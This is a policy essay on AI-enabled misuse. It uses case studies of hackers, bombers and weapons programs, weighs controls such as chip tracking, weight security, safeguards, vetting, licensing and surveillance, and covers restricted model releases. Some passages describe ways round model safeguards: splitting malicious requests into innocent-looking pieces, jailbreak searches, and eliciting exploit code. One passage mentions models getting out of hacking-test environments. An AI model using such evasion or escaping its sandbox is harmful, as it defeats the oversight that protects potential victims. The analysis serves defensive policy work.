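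AI companies can see some of what attackers do with their models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques an attacker used was once a way to judge how dangerous they were, but it now barely distinguishes beginners from experts.

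Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malicious software. Only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another deep inside a victim's network, which is harder. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. AI may be making attackers more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at noticing dangerous ones. The 832 accounts include only banned accounts with enough detail to analyze, and Anthropic designed the risk scores itself.

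The company's September report describes individual operations that it chose because they were notable, not typical. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case, an attacker used a single stolen token, which works like a password, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of a theft that reached the data of roughly 200 organizations through one software supplier.

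AI clearly affected at least the speed and scale of these operations. The criminals wanted money and presumably expected to survive and spend it, so the threat of prison could in principle deter them. The cases also show that the budget entry in a specification can mislead, because an actor with very little money may still be able to run expensive models. One attacker used AI access stolen from a victim for about three weeks.

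Anthropic reported that an Iranian user building tools to spy on other Iranians had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A specification that lists "a public service with normal safeguards" should therefore state whether the actor knows how to split up requests in this way.

### Attackers who did not expect to live

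On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person killed. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025).

The AI probably made little difference. OpenAI told reporters, in a statement carried by Scripps News, that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. The company had an interest in playing down its product's role, but his questions do look like ones a search engine could answer, and he had years of military training.

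He clearly didn't mean to survive. An FBI official quoted in OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025) said the explosion "ultimately appears to be a tragic case of suicide". But he also left a note calling it a "wakeup call" for the country, so he wanted to send a message as well as die. The police department's final report in November 2025 left his motive largely unresolved, and Fox News reported that the military had classified the manifesto on his phone.

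The bombing in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, is closer to the omnicidal motives that worry writers on catastrophic risk. Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. He believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it. He probably meant to die, judging by the statements he left.

Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives, according to the federal criminal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with bomb-making chemicals. The complaint doesn't establish that Bartkus would have failed without the program. He had a longstanding interest in explosives and, if the accusation was right, a human supplier. Park died in custody in June 2025, before the evidence could be tested at trial.

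A threat model that classified people by belief would put Bartkus close to VHEMT, the voluntary extinction movement. Bartkus was far from capable of causing a catastrophe. Both he and Livelsberger were non-self-preserving actors, and AI helped them with questions that people could already answer in other ways.

### Weapons engineers and scientists in 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 involve people with much more expertise. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with separate jobs such as writing and checking code. The group was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

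In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz notes that the context points to the Houthis, an armed movement that governs territory. AI seems to have saved the group a good deal of skilled labor, though the group still had no working weapon that Anthropic knew of. There is no sign that the engineers wanted to die, and their leaders have a government to lose. Anthropic blocked many of the engineers' requests and banned the accounts, but by then the engineers had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

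The biological cases are harder to judge. Anthropic found working scientists using its models from countries where it doesn't offer them. One group sought help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company's filter blocked those requests. Another researcher, mostly using weaker models, spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. That work could help people recognize a dangerous strain in nature or create one.

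Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, but Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published details don't settle whether the scientists were developing weapons. One grant involved a military research institute, which is a reason for concern, but militaries also fund vaccines.

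Scientists in a weapons program may not know what their work is for. Anthropic says that thousands of people in the Soviet biological weapons program thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The company also suspects that users who openly state a wish to cause harm are often less capable, since a skilled attacker would hide it. If so, a list of people who have threatened mass murder to a chatbot would not reliably identify those able to commit it.

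### Could terrorists destroy humanity?

None of these cases came close to threatening civilization. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman nevertheless identify three ways terrorists might do such harm: existential attack, existential spoilers and systemic harm.

An existential attack would cause the catastrophe directly, for example with an engineered disease. A spoiler would stop others from preventing a catastrophe that was already on its way. For example, a group that couldn't make a pandemic virus might still be able to sabotage vaccine production during a natural pandemic. Systemic harm would come from damage that spreads through the systems societies depend on.

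The three need separate specifications. The spoiler in this example needs access to a factory and good timing, and it might need no biological skill. The biology trials therefore provide almost no evidence about it, and the cyber studies may be more relevant. But a spoiler depends on a disaster it didn't create, so it could be capable for years without getting an opportunity.

### Why past failures offer limited comfort

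Suppose 20 groups have tried to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The probability that all of them fail is 0.99^20, or 82 percent, so 20 failures would be unsurprising. If AI then raises the chance of success to 10 percent, the probability that at least one of the next 20 attempts succeeds is 88 percent. No one could have predicted this from the earlier failures alone, because they happened before AI raised the chance of success.

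Even if nothing had changed, 20 failures would be fairly weak evidence, because a true success rate of nearly 14 percent would still produce 20 failures in a row about one time in 20. The record is more useful for showing why attackers failed. AI may remove the obstacle if they lacked technical knowledge, but better technical advice might not have helped if members quarreled or someone informed the police.

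The reverse mistake is to treat a high test score as a forecast of an attack. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the Boston laboratory, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices who could consult it completed the core tasks no more often than those who could not.

A high score can multiply an attack's chance of success and still leave that chance small. Suppose an attack has four independent steps: planning it (a 10 percent chance of success), making the weapon (5 percent), staying hidden (50 percent) and releasing it (30 percent). The chance of completing all four is 0.075 percent. If AI raises the chance of a good plan to 80 percent and changes nothing else, the total rises eightfold to 0.6 percent, which means the attack still fails more than 99 times in 100.

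For a large enough catastrophe, that change could matter a great deal. With ten attempts a year, the average wait for a success would fall from about 133 years to about 17. But the steps probably aren't independent, because someone who can't write a plan without AI is also likely to struggle in the laboratory. The chance that the whole attack succeeds would then rise less than eightfold.

The figure of ten attempts a year has to come from another source, because tests of models and volunteers don't measure how many people want to commit mass murder. If nobody tried, there would be no attacks, however well the models or volunteers scored.

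## Choosing controls where deterrence may fail

An attacker usually needs several things at once, such as a capable model, certain materials, a vulnerable target, and enough time before anyone notices. Removing any one of them can stop the attack, whatever the motive. A capability specification already lists these needs, so an analyst can look for a control to block each one. The analyst can then use the record of motive to help decide whether a threat of punishment is worth adding.

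| What the actor needs | Control that removes it | When punishment helps as well |
|---|---|---|
| A large datacenter | Chip tracking and export licenses | The owner is a company or government with a lot to lose |
| The weights of a closed model | Security at the developer | The thieves fear prison and no state protects them |
| Dangerous help from an online model | Filters, monitoring and vetting of users | The users fear prison, as most criminals and hobbyists do |
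| An open-weight model that is already public | None, so remove something else | The actor fears capture and investigators could identify it |
| Dangerous DNA or germs | Screening of orders | The buyer or the supplier fears prosecution |
| An insider | Background checks, and two people for sensitive work | The insider wants to keep a career and stay free |
| A weak target | Software patches, vaccines, air filters | The attacker hopes to survive |
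| Months without discovery | Tips, investigation and surveillance | Accomplices fear prison, even if the attacker doesn't |
| Freedom to run a risky experiment | Licenses and inspections | The penalty is for the unsafe act and doesn't wait for an accident |

Controls don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. With an open-weight model, the five computing graduates who might cause a power cut had a 74 percent chance of staying hidden and then a 30 percent chance of success, which gave them a 22 percent chance overall. Grid operators alone could bring this below the 10 percent threshold by cutting the chance of success to 13 percent. Police alone could do so by raising the monthly chance of discovery from 5 to 17 percent. If police raised it to 10 percent, grid operators would only need to cut the chance of success to 18 percent. Two moderate improvements are probably easier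 than one large one, and they work equally well against the terrorist cell and the hobbyists.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three nonproliferation measures. Compute security means tracking high-end AI chips. Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. AI security means building safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

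Compute security works best against an actor who has to train a frontier model, which can take hundreds of thousands of chips. It does little to control small numbers of chips. Export controls, for example, would hardly affect the five graduates. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls these controls useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

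Information security matters only when the developer of a dangerous model keeps its weights private. A developer that could keep out ten experienced hackers would protect its weights from most criminals and terrorists, though perhaps not from a top intelligence service. A model's abilities can also leak without theft of the weights, through distillation, in which another developer trains a model on its answers.

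AI security is most useful against unskilled people who use an online service, because they can't remove the safeguards and the company can monitor their requests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when capable models run on local hardware, companies can't monitor their use or enforce safeguards.

A small team with a downloaded model therefore gets past all three measures. Each would be a minor obstacle for a government like North Korea's, which has the money to buy smuggled chips and the hackers to attempt a theft. The measures are most effective against actors between these extremes, such as a rich sect that wants a frontier model but has no intelligence service.

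### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

A developer can keep an ability from attackers without withholding it from everyone by releasing it only to selected organizations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By then the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organizations in June, and that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

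The second way is to release the model to the public but filter what it does. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved such a handoff. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

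The filters are deliberately too strict. At launch they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including those from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent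 of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

Restricted access has since become routine. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

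### Vetting brings actor types back

A company that offers a dangerous ability to only some people has to decide whom to trust. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security professionals, which the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo identification or business registration |
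| Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-ins, writing attack tools | Background checks, plus evidence such as professional certificates |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | In-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic can't see what applicants intend, so it asks who they are and whom they work for. These are actor types, which the capability approach was meant to avoid. It is reasonable to use them here, since the company already knows that the model is dangerous and is trying to estimate how likely each user is to misuse it. But actor types still have the same blind spots. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax scientist, had the sort of employer and record that help an applicant pass vetting, while a gifted independent researcher can't get past the lowest tier. The June order used an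 even cruder type, which excluded Anthropic's own foreign employees but would have let in any American.

The program's limits on the number of users and its requirement to replace access keys every seven days reduce the damage from a stolen account, whatever type of actor stole it.

Vetting can also strengthen deterrence. If the five graduates applied for Defense Access as individual researchers, they would have to identify themselves to the company that records their requests. That should worry the hobbyists and any member of the cell who fears prison, but not someone who expects to die in the attack.

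### How long does denial last?

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This lag limits how long a restricted release can keep an ability from someone who can run a downloaded model.

The lag can be much shorter for a particular task. In June, Anthropic gave weaker models the problems from the Amazon report. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could produce the same attack code. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier K2 models. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift the order, but any analyst should make this comparison. If a freely available model can do the same task, restricting the stronger model doesn't prevent an attacker from doing it. The result doesn't cover the more advanced hacking for which Anthropic had restricted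 Mythos.

Chip rules might lengthen the lag. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas datacenters without having to import them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. An ability that just missed one release might then take a year to appear, instead of about six months.

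A rule aimed at Chinese companies could indirectly delay a terrorist group on another continent, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Toner's main objection to long-term denial is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. A government that wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on the few largest training projects, but the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level that smaller projects can reach as costs fall. Toner observes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

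She compares this with an imaginary world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear nonproliferation never required such broad surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restricting AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that restrictions block helpful uses along with harmful ones.

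### Denial or defense?

Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalent an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help utilities rework their security, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner, who isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these only as a sketch. Mythos Preview's restricted release is a good example of the approach, though finding 10,000 flaws is easier than getting every owner of the affected software to install the fixes.

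Hendrycks and colleagues favor denial partly because they think some kinds of attack are much easier than defense. A germ can spread around the world in weeks, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year even though scientists had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Power and water companies often run old equipment that they can't easily shut down to update, so even if better AI finds the flaws in it, they may go unfixed.

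Suppose utilities repair a fixed share of their remaining weak systems each month, and attackers get the dangerous model after either 8 or 12 months.

| Share repaired each month | Still weak after 8 months | Still weak after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 85% | 78% |
| 10 percent | 43% | 28% |
| 20 percent | 17% | 7% |

Four extra months of denial achieve almost nothing when the repair rate is 2 percent a month. They help a good deal at 10 percent, but doubling the repair rate helps more. Denial is therefore most useful when somebody is using the extra time, and a threat model that relies on a delay should specify who is doing what during it.

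The reply about old equipment and slow vaccines gives a reason to value each month of delay more, but it doesn't show that governments can sustain the delay. Toner seems right that they can't indefinitely delay the spread of a fixed level of capability without becoming very intrusive. She also admits that adaptation may fail, since AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, and she supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about whether denial is a permanent solution or a way to buy time.

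Defenders can also try to shift the balance between attack and defense. Toner thinks the newest models can help protect against attacks by older ones, but only in some cases and to some extent. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by funding disease monitoring and air filtration while discouraging research into easier ways to enrich uranium. Funders and governments are better placed to act on this recommendation than a company about to release a model.

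### Licenses and liability for imprudent actors

An imprudent actor won't try very hard to get around a control, because it doesn't think it is doing anything terrible. Licensing is therefore more promising against imprudent actors than against terrorists, who don't apply for licenses. Any penalty should apply to the unsafe act, whether or not it causes an accident.

Requiring a license can reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, there was an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 laboratories would wrongly go ahead. Suppose they all need permission from one regulator, which has the same 10 percent chance of error but decides only once. The chance falls to 0.1 × 0.88, or about 9 percent. If the regulator instead judged each application separately, with independent errors, the chance would be 18 percent. The regulator should therefore rule on the type of experiment, so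 that laboratories can't keep applying until one is wrongly approved. Neither figure holds if the regulator relies on the same mistaken study as the laboratories.

For AI developers, the equivalent would be a license to run hacking tests. Before the tests began, an inspector independent of the developer and its contractor could check that the models had no internet connection. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the inspector should try to get out of the test environment, because the written instructions wrongly said there was no connection.

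Liability makes the actor pay for harm to others, but a small laboratory can't pay for a catastrophe and may not expect one. Compulsory insurance helps with both problems. If an insurer put the chance of an accident at 5 percent, the premium for covering a loss of 500 would be at least 25, and the laboratory would have to pay it before starting work, even if it thought the risk was negligible. But no insurer could cover a pandemic in full, and insurers have little experience to base a price on. For the worst outcomes, regulators would have to fall back on inspections or a ban.

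### Preventive policing and its dangers

Only strong defenses or somebody who notices in time can stop a person who is ready to die, works alone and already has the means. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. The remaining option is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare a mass killing.

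Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global economic output.

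Bostrom's case for preparing early is that such a system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. A government could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should do this. He says his paper leaves out most of the arguments against it, and that the case for it depends on how likely such a dangerous technology is to exist.

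Even a very accurate system for identifying people who are planning attacks would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning an attack, and the system flags 99 percent of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

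The most serious objection is that governments might use the system for other purposes. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who warned in 2013 that an architecture of surveillance, once built, would be "difficult to dismantle" and could come under the control of people who would misuse it. Bostrom acknowledges that it might help despots put down rebellions and help a majority persecute people who live differently. As one safeguard, he suggests designing the system to work only if several independent parties agree. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, but this assumes that its safeguards would survive the crisis.

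Bostrom's argument from the threat of mass destruction justifies surveillance only of acts that nearly everyone condemns. But he also says the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, and those savings depend on the kind of wider use that critics fear.

Much narrower measures are available while few people have the dangerous skill. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, closer tracking of equipment, and better protection for whistleblowers. If investigators watched only the roughly 30,000 people who can assemble an influenza virus, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 30 cases, few enough to look into individually. All 30 people would almost certainly be innocent, so investigators should talk to them rather than arrest them. If AI spread the skill to 1.4 million people, as in Righetti's scenario, the same rate would produce 1,400 cases,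 and there would be no obvious list of people to watch. Targeted policing is therefore also a temporary solution.

### Signs that a control is failing

An analyst should choose the warning signs when choosing the control, because afterwards it is tempting to explain them away.

| Control | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Auditors can't find some of the chips, or a small cluster trains a model with the dangerous ability |
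| Protection of weights | Stolen weights appear online, or a rival's model closely imitates the original |
| Safeguards | One technique unlocks many kinds of harmful help, or an unrestricted model gives the same help |
| Vetting | An approved account takes part in an attack, or genuine defenders wait months for access |
| DNA screening | Buyers split an order among suppliers, or use one that doesn't screen |
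| Defense | Known weaknesses remain when open-weight models catch up |
| Licensing and inspection | Risky work moves to places without inspectors, or accidents happen in laboratories that passed |
| Insurance | Premiums are the same for careful and careless laboratories |
| Preventive policing | Police use the data for unrelated offenses, or false alarms leave no time for real ones |

Some of these signs are easy to miss because the control appears to be working. If a company blocks fewer dangerous requests each month, attackers may have been discouraged, or they may have moved to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. To find out, the company can have testers attempt the same task with the best downloadable model. If the testers succeed, the specification's entry for model access is out of date, and the analyst has to find something else in the first table that attackers need and someone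 can still withhold.
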